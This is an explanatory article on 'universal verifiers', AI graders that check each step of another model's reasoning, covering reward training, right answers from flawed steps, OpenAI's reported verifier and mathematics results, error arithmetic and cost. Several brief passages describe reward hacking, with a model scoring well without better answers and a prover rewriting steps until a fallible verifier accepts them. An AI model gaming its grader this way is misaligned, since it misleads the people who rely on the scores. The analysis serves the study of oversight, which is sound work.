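# Universal verifiers: checking every step of an AI model's reasoning where answers cannot be checked automatically

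## The problem: judging reasoning when there is no answer key

A universal verifier is an AI model that judges the work of another AI model in any field, including fields without an answer key. The idea comes from training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers improve these models by scoring their answers. A simple program can do the scoring in mathematics and programming, but nobody has such a program for legal opinions or treatment plans. If a model could grade that kind of work reliably, developers could train models on it much as they now do on algebra.

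In the most demanding version of the idea, the verifier judges every step of the reasoning behind an answer. This takes a lot of computation, and it is worthwhile only if the judgments are accurate and checking a few well-chosen steps would not work just as well.

The prover is the model whose answer and reasoning are being checked. The verifier is the person, program or model that decides whether to accept the prover's work. When a teacher marks a chatbot's solution to an equation, the chatbot is the prover and the teacher is the verifier.

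### Training by reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each with probabilities that depend on billions of internal numbers. Reinforcement learning adjusts those numbers. The trainer poses a question, collects several attempts, scores each one, and changes the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open language model, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program scores attempts by checking whether they are correct.

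*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used the method at scale to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The only other reward was for correct formatting. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

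The arithmetic of one update is short. DeepSeek's algorithm draws 16 attempts at a question and gives attempt *i* the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

where r_i is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over all 16. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while twelve are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in a right attempt, and pushes down every token in a wrong one.

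There were 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, and the program graded about 5.3 million attempts in total. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each of 5.3 million legal opinions, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 440 years.

Proof-checking software is another automatic check. Lean, for example, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every inference follows fixed rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds win-or-loss results in games and database look-ups for factual questions. It also argues that a fixed check removes the danger of a flawed learned grader, so the only remaining failure is work that passes the check without being correct.

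That remaining failure is fairly common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming problems with imperfect tests and found that 8.8% of the rewarded programs were false positives, which passed the tests in use but failed stricter ones. In an audit of 2,821 such cases, close to half of the programs were wrong, and the rest had failed for reasons such as a defective strict test or a timeout. Answer keys have errors too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions, and judged the official answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out conditions under which a faulty check lets reward rise while correctness falls. A "verifiable" task is therefore one that can be scored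 easily and repeatably, but as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, the check is not guaranteed to match the goal.

### Fields without a check

A non-verifiable domain is a field in which no program or answer key can settle whether an answer is right. For example, two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a merger would break competition law. No court may ever hear the case, and if one does, it will rule years after the trainer needed a score. Outcomes are also an unreliable check on a treatment plan, because patients sometimes recover despite a bad plan or die despite a good one. When the question is which research project to fund, nobody ever sees what the rejected projects would have produced.

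Some questions in these fields do have answer keys, such as the multiple-choice questions on medical licensing exams, which a program can mark. But choosing an option from A to D is very different from writing a treatment plan, and *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, warns that a model can choose the correct option through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. It cites a study in which accuracy on a US licensing exam fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when the test required explanations.

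The usual substitute for an automatic check is a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its predictions are then used to score the first model's answers during training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Guo and colleagues used such a reward model for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage, because longer training against it can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without giving better answers. They name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

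The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports an argument by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that the more verifiable a task is, the more it can be automated. On this view, AI advanced quickly in mathematics, code and structured games because they have built-in feedback.

Training also works in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, in the sense that it produces answers a judge prefers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small model in different ways. One copy trained only on chat prompts, graded by a learned reward model, and another trained on mathematics with an automatic check. The chat-trained copy scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% for the mathematics-trained copy. On a test of open-ended conversation, their win rates were 61.2% and 29.9%.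 But preference is weak evidence of good reasoning. A client who asks for a legal opinion needs a sound argument, and may be just as pleased with a fluent argument that has a flaw in it.

### A right answer from wrong steps

Suppose that x + 9 = 4, and the question asks for |x|, the size of x without its sign. A prover writes:

1. The equation is x + 9 = 4.
2. Move the 9 to the other side: x = 9 − 4.
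3. So x = 5.
4. So |x| = 5.

The answer is right despite an error in the reasoning. Line 2 has the subtraction backwards, since x is 4 − 9 = −5. Line 3 follows correctly from line 2 but carries over its mistake. Line 4 drops the sign, which removes all trace of the error. If the problem had been to find x itself, the same working would have led to a wrong answer.

A step is one unit of written reasoning that a verifier can judge right or wrong given what comes before it. Here each line is a step, and line 2 is the first wrong one. An outcome reward is a training score based only on the final answer, and these four lines get the full score of 1. If they were one of the four right attempts in the example above, training would raise the probability of the tokens in line 2 as strongly as those in line 1. A process reward scores each step, so line 2 would get 0.

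How to label the steps after the first mistake is a matter of convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a language task, marked every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) left the steps after the first mistake unlabelled.

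Other kinds of error can also leave the final answer correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sort these errors into six types. They illustrate one with a solver who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same method fails on 13/39, where crossing out the threes gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a flawed positive as an attempt with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Using another model to detect these, they estimated that 20% to 40% of correct attempts by three models of the time were flawed. When they trained a model on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%. Results were much worse on olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing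 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 455 of them, in which only 12.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution. The paper's own tests suggest that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models.

More recently, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, and a verifier that checked only conclusions would pass all 24. But the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. In one, the model essentially had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, goes down, and so answered "down", which happened to be right. In the other 22,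 the model had repaired or abandoned the mistake, the mistake was in a side remark, or it was a calculation slip that didn't change the answer.

A recent model that gets a hard physics question right usually has a decent argument for its answer, but this is reassuring only if we already know the answer is right. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. The reasoning, which supplements the answer key in mathematics, may be most of the evidence in a non-verifiable domain.

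### What to ask of a verifier

A verifier is sound if it rejects wrong answers, except with a small stated probability. One that accepts at most one wrong answer in a hundred is sound with an error of 1%. A verifier is complete if it accepts right answers with good reasoning, also except with a small stated probability. A program makes a completeness error if it rejects "120 minutes" because the answer key has "2 hours" (example adapted from V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*). A useful verifier needs both properties, since one that rejects every answer is perfectly sound but never accepts a right one.

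Soundness, in this sense, is a promise about answers. A correct answer key is sound, and it still lets the backwards subtraction through.

Coverage is the share of important steps that the verifier checks. Suppose all four lines above are important. A verifier that checks lines 1, 3 and 4 but skips line 2 has 75% coverage and finds nothing wrong, because the slip is in line 2. Full coverage does not guarantee soundness, because a verifier can check line 2 and still not notice the slip. This is called a missed error. Flagging line 1, which is correct, would be a false alarm.

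In a non-verifiable domain, many reasoning steps depend on something the verifier cannot determine by itself. For these steps, it can use an oracle, a source of answers treated as a black box, such as human judgement or a database. For example, a verifier checking a treatment plan might rely on a physician's answer about whether two drugs are safe together. Each query costs money, and the answer may be wrong.

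Universal verifiers rest on the hope that checking is easier than solving. In their survey, V and colleagues call this difference the asymmetry of verification, and note that checking can also be the harder task. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, much less than solving it, because the puzzle has few rules and no hidden places for an error. But a reviewer who must catch every flaw in a long program may well have a harder job than the person who wrote it.

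### Every step, or selected steps

Reliable judgement is scarce, and there are two ways to use it. In every-step checking, the verifier judges each step of the written reasoning. In selective checking, it judges only some steps, which are chosen at random, by an opponent or by a protocol.

Labelling every step takes much more labour than checking a final answer against a key, even for short problems. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels from people for 75,000 solutions to school-competition mathematics problems. That is about eleven labels per solution, compared with one comparison per solution when there is a key. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. An expert can label all 12 steps or only the final regulatory verdict. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines intermediate settings, with a label at every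 k-th step. Labelling at fixed intervals is a crude way to save labour, though, because the mistake may be between two labelled steps.

Debate is a protocol in which two models argue and a weaker judge rules on a small part of the dispute. Each model has an incentive to point the judge to the worst step in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to read the rest.

Checking every step avoids having to trust anyone's choice of which steps to check, but it covers only what the prover wrote down. Mang and colleagues call it a "miracle step" when a correct expression appears after muddled reasoning with no derivation behind it. A verifier can pass every written line around such a jump without detecting the missing reasoning, unless it also treats a missing justification as an error.

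### Every field is not every step

"Universal" refers to the range of fields in which a verifier works, and "every step" to how much of a single piece of work it examines. Neither implies the other, though people often confuse them.

Checking every step and working across many fields are separate abilities. Lean checks every step, but only of proofs written in its own language. The reward model that Lightman and colleagues trained scores every step, but its training labels come only from mathematics. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) uses "universal" for a model meant to handle any task that involves images, and that model judges the visual outcome. OpenAI's system is also universal in the sense of range, since The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* describes it as rating answers even in creative writing. A model that grades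 both essays and proofs may not check the steps of either, so success across fields is poor evidence of step-by-step checking. A model that checks algebra carefully may also do very badly on contract law.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether one verifier could have both properties. Company reports can show that a firm uses a verifier and what its models then achieved, but without error rates they can't show whether the verifier is sound. Arithmetic can show how assumed rates of missed errors and false alarms affect long arguments and the cost of checking them. Theorems can guarantee soundness even against a prover that is trying to deceive, if their assumptions hold. Tests of error finding measure how often a model locates a wrong step that experts have already marked. Training experiments test whether a verifier remains reliable once a prover has learned what it rewards, since a verifier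 that does well on a fixed test may then do badly. Studies in medicine, law, research and computer tasks come closest to the intended use, but they have to rely on someone's judgement in place of an answer key. Experiments with judges measure whether a weaker judge reaches the right verdict more often with help from a debate, a single adviser or a step-by-step critique.

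## Company reports: OpenAI's universal verifier and its models' proofs

The name "universal verifier" became public in August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, when the subscription technology news site The Information published "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon" by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. According to summaries that circulated at the time, the verifier is a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers, but the technical details were unclear.

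The Decoder, summarizing The Information's reporting on GPT-5, said that OpenAI had also used the verifier in the model that had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also said that Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, thought this training system could form the basis of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that reasons as well as people do in general. Both reports probably come from the same leak, so The Decoder's shouldn't count as independent confirmation. None of these accounts includes an error rate for the verifier.

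### What OpenAI's staff said about the Olympiad model

The International Math Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and its problems ask for proofs that can be several pages long. In July 2025 OpenAI's experimental model worked on that year's six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. It solved five of them and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the announcement by Alexander Wei, who did most of the work, that the team achieved this result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology".

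Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu came closest to describing the verifier on the record, in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). She said that earlier reasoning models were good at tasks that are easy to verify, and that proofs are harder to evaluate. She credited the result partly to "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", and said that people at OpenAI were now applying this beyond mathematics. She also said "It's not in GPT‑5". Neither she nor Wei used the name "universal verifier" in the interview. If she meant the same system, GPT-5's abilities are not evidence about it, even though the name became public in stories about GPT-5.

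In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that progress on hard-to-verify tasks was the early sign that excited the team. Noam Brown, the third member, said that the team used general-purpose methods for such tasks, which OpenAI had used or planned to use in other systems. He said the system ran several agents in parallel, but that the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the techniques. The team had avoided Lean, the proof-checking language, because it wanted methods for ordinary language. Wei explained that they made this choice because informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than formalization does.

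OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists to judge the final proofs, and the three who graded each one agreed unanimously on whether it was correct. Their verdicts are good evidence about the prover but much weaker evidence about the verifier, which would have been used earlier, during training. We can infer that whatever supplied the training scores was good enough for the model to learn from. That is a fairly weak requirement, which the preference-based reward model in Yin and colleagues' experiment also met.

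It's also debatable how far Olympiad proofs resemble work in a non-verifiable domain. OpenAI's team called them hard to verify, while The Decoder put the Olympiad among the verifiable tasks. Both descriptions are reasonable, because no simple program can mark a proof written in English, but three medallists can read it and agree. Wei gave such agreement as a reason for working on mathematics, since readers of a poem would disagree more. So a gold medal is weak evidence that the same grader could grade poetry or legal opinions.

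On the sixth problem, the model used a lot of computation and then gave no answer. Hsu and Wei were pleased, because older models tended to make something up. Brown had heard from mathematicians that these convincing wrong answers were the main nuisance, since they had to check each one carefully for mistakes such as a reversed inequality. But we can't tell from one blank answer whether a separate verifier had rejected the attempts or the prover had learned when to give up.

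OpenAI does not appear to have published a technical description of the universal verifier since then. Its system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's training and safety, describes in general terms how OpenAI trains its reasoning models, using reinforcement learning. The most closely related work in OpenAI's list of research is a 2024 project on prover-verifier games, which trains a model to write solutions that are easier to check.

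### Guesses on LessWrong, and where "every step" comes from

Because there was no paper to read, people on LessWrong, an internet forum where AI is often discussed, tried to work out the method from news stories. The simplest guess was that OpenAI uses a language model as a judge and gives it advantages over the prover, such as more computation, more information and better tools. Training then treats the judge's verdicts as correct and pushes the prover towards answers the judge considers accurate. Some found this underwhelming as an explanation for a supposed breakthrough, but it fits the reporting well, since the summaries describe roughly this kind of judge, one that researches an answer before grading it.

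A commenter who posts as ProverEstimator suggested that OpenAI's verifier might use a relative of prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be correct. The commenter thought this approach resembled OpenAI's prover-verifier games, but worried that the protocol might not scale because it relies on a human judge in its last round. The commenter also worried that the protocol examines only some of the claims, whereas "it sounds like their verifier does check every step".

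The claim about every step comes from that sentence. An anonymous commenter inferred it, and also wrote that it was hard to tell from the sources. The reporting doesn't support it. The summaries of The Information's article describe a model that grades answers, and The Decoder describes one that rates the quality of responses. Neither mentions steps. If anything, The Decoder's example of creative writing suggests the opposite, since a short story has no right or wrong steps. Hsu's remark about outputs that aren't single answers fits a grader that reads a whole proof and gives it one mark.

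The commenter's guess is somewhat plausible for mathematics, because a grader that was reliably right about long proofs would have to detect a mistake wherever it occurred. But it could do this without grading each step, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its grader is reliably right. Brown's remark about parallel agents isn't evidence either way, because it could describe a debate or many copies of a model trying the same problem. The reporting indicates that OpenAI has a grader meant for many fields, but not how much of each answer the grader examines.

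### First Proof

OpenAI has since published many proofs that outsiders could check. The share of these proofs that are correct depends on the prover as well as the verifier, so it doesn't show how good the verifier is. Suppose a strong prover writes 100 proofs, 90 of them correct, and a useless verifier accepts them all. Then 90% of the published proofs are correct. Now suppose a weak prover writes 100 proofs, only 10 of them correct, and an excellent verifier accepts nine of the correct proofs and one of the 90 wrong ones. The company publishes those ten, and again 90% are correct. To tell the two verifiers apart, an outsider would also have to see the rejected proofs.

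The first big public test was First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from 11 mathematicians who had solved them but kept the solutions unpublished. OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that at least six were likely to be correct, based on expert feedback, and The Sociable reports that problem 2 was among them. Doubts about one of the six came up almost immediately. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted on 20 February, reduced the number to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) and said the company now believed its attempt at problem 2 was wrong. It credited the official First Proof commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community, but did not name the person who found the flaw.

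So at least one wrong proof got through all of OpenAI's checks. Those checks combined several methods, so it would be unfair to attribute the missed error to the universal verifier. OpenAI's staff passed drafts back and forth between the new model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. They suggested that the model retry promising strategies, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls this a "chaotic sprint" and says that the human prompting broke the rules. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

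The episode shows how much skilled labour it takes to judge such work. Scientific American described most of the submissions from all entrants as "very convincing nonsense", and expected that experts would need days to vet them. Experts also have to decide what counts as a mistake. In the second round, in June 2026, the organisers accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch. Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline by this standard, so the final scores depended partly on judgement. A verifier that correctly flagged every flaw would have disagreed with the organisers on some proofs.

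The third round, in October 2026, was a much better experiment. Five AI systems had 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Wrong answers lost points, so a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it incorrectly. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much, but the results do not separate the effect of better checking from that of more attempts.

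The human grading also took a lot of expert time. Thirty reviewers worked for two days, a total of 60 days of work, to grade at most 50 solutions to problems that were known to have solutions of 12 pages or less. Experts could not do this for the millions of attempts in a training run, but their grades would be very useful for testing a model that does the grading instead. An outsider could run the verifier on the same solutions and count its missed errors and false alarms, but OpenAI has not given outsiders access to it.

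### The October 2026 results

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company was working with an independent group of advisers on how to review and communicate such results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied a mass release on 6 October, says that the group's advice shaped how OpenAI published the results, including the rules for revising and citing the papers. The advice was about procedure rather than checking the proofs.

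The release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the collection in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved, and another 27% were solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof came with 42% of the results. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

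For the results with a complete Lean proof, Lean does what the commenter imagined OpenAI's verifier doing, so nobody has to trust the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and at the time of the analysis nobody had done this for the whole collection. This can be easy, as with the release's 199-page proof that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

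More than half of the results had no complete Lean proof. For these, checking every written step covers the whole argument only if someone has also checked the results those steps cite. One paper settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. A reader could check every line of the proof and still miss an error in one of the other papers.

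The three withdrawals and 14 repairs are the best public evidence of how often OpenAI's own checking misses mistakes. Together they make up 17 out of 372, or a little under 5%. But readers had spent only four days with hundreds of difficult papers, so they may not have found every mistake. We also can't work out how reliably the checking rejected bad proofs. The model produced no publishable result for roughly 3,600 problems, and for many of these it may have written a proof that someone or something then rejected. Leech and colleagues found the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the published results.

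OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it published three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical result came with a Lean proof and implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups of researchers to understand the results, and the experts recommended a different way of releasing each one. Even with the Lean proof, people still had to work out why the mathematical result is true and what else follows from it.

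## The arithmetic of checking every step: errors, false alarms and cost

OpenAI has not published error rates for its verifier, but we can work out how low they would have to be. An argument of N = 200 steps, at 100 tokens a step, runs to about 15,000 words, the length of a long legal opinion. Suppose a verifier judges each step once and accepts the argument only if every step passes. Let a be the probability that it flags a correct step (a false alarm) and b the probability that it passes a wrong one (a missed error). We assume for now that the verdicts are independent, so a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

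### Small error rates over 200 steps

If a verifier wrongly flags each correct step with probability a, independently of the others, a sound argument of N steps passes with probability (1 − a)^N. For a 200-step argument and a false alarm rate of 1%, this is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the verifier rejects most sound arguments. At 0.1%, about 82% pass. For 95% to pass, the verifier can wrongly flag only about one in 3,900 correct steps.

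Missed errors don't build up in this way. If exactly one step is wrong, the verifier misses it with probability b, no matter how many other steps it checks.

Suppose b is 20%, a is 1%, and half of all arguments are sound while the other half contain one flaw. The verifier passes 13.4% of the sound arguments and 2.7% of the flawed ones, so an accepted argument has an 83% chance of being sound. This probability would be almost the same for an argument of 20 steps or 2,000, because false alarms make acceptance rarer but no less reliable. Rejection, however, is weak evidence of a flaw, since a rejected argument still has a 47% chance of being sound, barely below the initial 50%. A person would have to check the flagged steps, though a sound argument would have only two on average.

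The 13% figure assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across arguments. If they all occur in a tenth of the arguments, perhaps because the verifier handles unusual notation badly, the average rate can still be 1%, but 90% of sound arguments pass. So it's better to measure how often whole arguments pass than to calculate it from the error rate for single steps.

### Asking three times

An obvious remedy is to collect three verdicts on each step and follow the majority. If the verdicts are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from a to 3a² − 2a³, and the missed-error rate from b to 3b² − 2b³. Another rule is to flag a step if any of the three verdicts flags it. With a = 1% and b = 20%, the results are:

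| Rule for each step | False alarms | Missed errors | Sound arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1% | 20% | 13% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 10.4% | 94% |
| Any flag out of three | 3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The majority rule nearly solves the false-alarm problem, but only halves the missed errors. For a subtle flaw that the verifier misses more than half the time, it increases the chance of a miss. If b is 60%, a majority of three misses the flaw 65% of the time, while the any-flag rule misses it 22% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when models judged whole competition proofs. Majority voting barely improved the results, while rejecting a proof on any single flag improved them steadily, though it also rejected some correct proofs. The any-flag rule is much more practical for a few verdicts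 on a whole proof than for 600 verdicts on its steps.

These calculations assume that the three verdicts are independent. Suppose instead that one flaw in ten is invisible to all three verifiers, and that they miss other flaws independently. The majority rule then misses 13% of flaws, and the any-flag rule misses 10% instead of 0.8%. Adding more verifiers with the same blind spot can't bring either figure below 10%.

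Real models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. In general, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes and three judges worth 1.7. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but so are many judgments in non-verifiable domains.

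*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a similar result on a legal knowledge test with an answer key. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Choosing three very good verifiers may not help much either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

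### Checking 20 steps instead of 200

Now suppose that a verifier checks each of the 200 steps with probability 0.1, about 20 steps in total, and never misses a flaw in a step it checks. It catches a single flaw 10% of the time. With k flaws, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 88% for twenty flaws. Random checks are therefore good for finding out whether a prover is careless, but they usually miss a single flaw that invalidates a proof. The probability of catching at least one flaw is also 88% across twenty arguments with one flaw each, so random checks can expose an unreliable prover even when they miss most of its flawed arguments.

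Random checking also raises fewer false alarms. With a = 1%, about 82% of sound arguments pass, compared with 13% when the verifier checks everything. But random checking is likely to miss a lone flaw. Debate tries to overcome this by giving an opponent a reason to search for the flaw. A lone flaw matters less if the argument is robust, meaning that small errors in its parts don't change the conclusion.

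### The cost in tokens

Our argument is 20,000 tokens long, so a verifier that checks it in one pass reads 20,000 tokens. If the verifier instead makes a separate call for each of the 200 steps, and every call rereads the argument up to that point, the first call reads 100 tokens, the second 200, and the last 20,000. The total is 100 × 200 × 201 / 2, or about 2 million tokens, and doubling the length of the argument roughly quadruples it. DeepSeek graded about 5.3 million attempts when it trained R1-Zero. If each had been as long as our argument, separate calls would have read more than 10 trillion tokens, against about 0.1 trillion for single passes. Software can avoid much of this repetition by storing the model's computations on text it has already read.

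The verifier also has to write, and tokens cost more to write than to read. Huang and colleagues count eight tokens read as one token written, based on the prices of the models they used. At that rate, reading two million tokens costs as much as writing 250,000. If the verifier writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each step, that adds 200,000 written tokens. The prover's argument was 20,000 tokens long, so checking it costs over 20 times as much as writing it.

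According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's systems for olympiad problems generate many candidate proofs and check each one 64 times, so a single problem can take thousands of calls to a model. Huang and colleagues' own method uses fewer checks. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks, and a proof with an obvious mistake needs only one.

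Separate calls are useful because language models tend to do worse on long inputs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep each call short. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. It then checks each block with only those premises and the statements of the earlier results the block uses. If we divided our argument into 20 blocks of ten steps and added 500 tokens of premises to each, the model would read 30,000 tokens in total during the checks. But it must first rewrite the whole argument, and the new version may not match the original. In an optional stage, the model compares the two versions and repairs any differences.

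### Errors that are not in any step

A verifier that checks all 200 steps without a mistake can still accept a bad argument. Every sentence in a treatment plan may be correct even though the plan fails to mention the patient's kidney disease. An opinion on a merger between two makers of sparkling water might wrongly treat all soft drinks as one market without saying so, and every written step could follow from that assumption. To catch such errors, the verifier has to check the whole answer for omissions and unstated assumptions, which is a much more open-ended task than checking whether line 57 follows from line 56.

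Reasoning may also consist of valid steps but never reach the required conclusion. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define a verifier as something that judges whether each step follows legitimately from what comes before it. They point out that this definition doesn't test whether the reasoning completes the proof. A list of true but irrelevant statements could therefore pass.

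A conclusion can be wrong even when each step is acceptable on its own. If a forecast multiplies 200 factors and each is half a percent too high, the result is about 2.7 times the correct value, even though a verifier might reasonably accept each error. If each step is 99% likely to be true given the steps before it, the chance that all 200 are true is only 13%. V and colleagues report a related criticism, that many step-scoring models treat steps as independent of each other, and describe a method that takes the dependence into account.

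Another common mistake is to use an earlier result as if it were stronger than it is. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a proof of a 2024 olympiad problem. One lemma showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first lemma and contains numbers of both signs. Their verifier caught the mistake. Writing out premises makes such errors easier to see, though it doesn't help with considerations that nobody wrote down.

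### Learning to verify from examples

So far we have assumed values for a and b. Balcan and colleagues ask how many examples it takes to learn a verifier with low error. The learner has a finite set H of candidate verifiers, and the theory assumes that one of them is perfect. The training examples are arguments from some fixed source, and for each an expert has marked the first faulty step or confirmed that there is none. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate is wrong on at most a share ε of new arguments from the same source, provided the number of examples is at least

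(1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The proof starts with a candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of arguments. It agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are |H| candidates, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. With m set by the formula, that chance is smaller than δ.

For about a million candidates (2^20), with ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,850 labelled arguments are enough. Here ε is the error rate for whole arguments, so 1% is far stricter than 1% per step. But a language model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the same formula gives a figure of more than a trillion examples. The result is useful for showing how the need for data grows, but much less useful for predicting how much a real verifier needs.

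The guarantee also fails when the prover can respond to the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier rejects step 57, the prover can rewrite it until a version passes. If the verifier accepts a wrong step with probability b = 20% and its verdicts are independent, ten versions of that step give the prover an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. The rewritten arguments may also be unlike anything in the training data.

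Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stronger goal, a verifier that rejects every faulty argument on most problems, wherever the argument came from. The same formula gives the number of training problems needed, but the assumptions are much more demanding. The learner must have a full list of the arguments that count as correct for each training problem, and the set of possible steps must be finite. The learner then treats every departure from the listed arguments as an example of an error, which protects against a prover that keeps rewriting its steps. But the verifier can also be expected to reject good arguments that aren't on the list, and for some tasks, such as writing a legal opinion on a merger, nobody can list them all.

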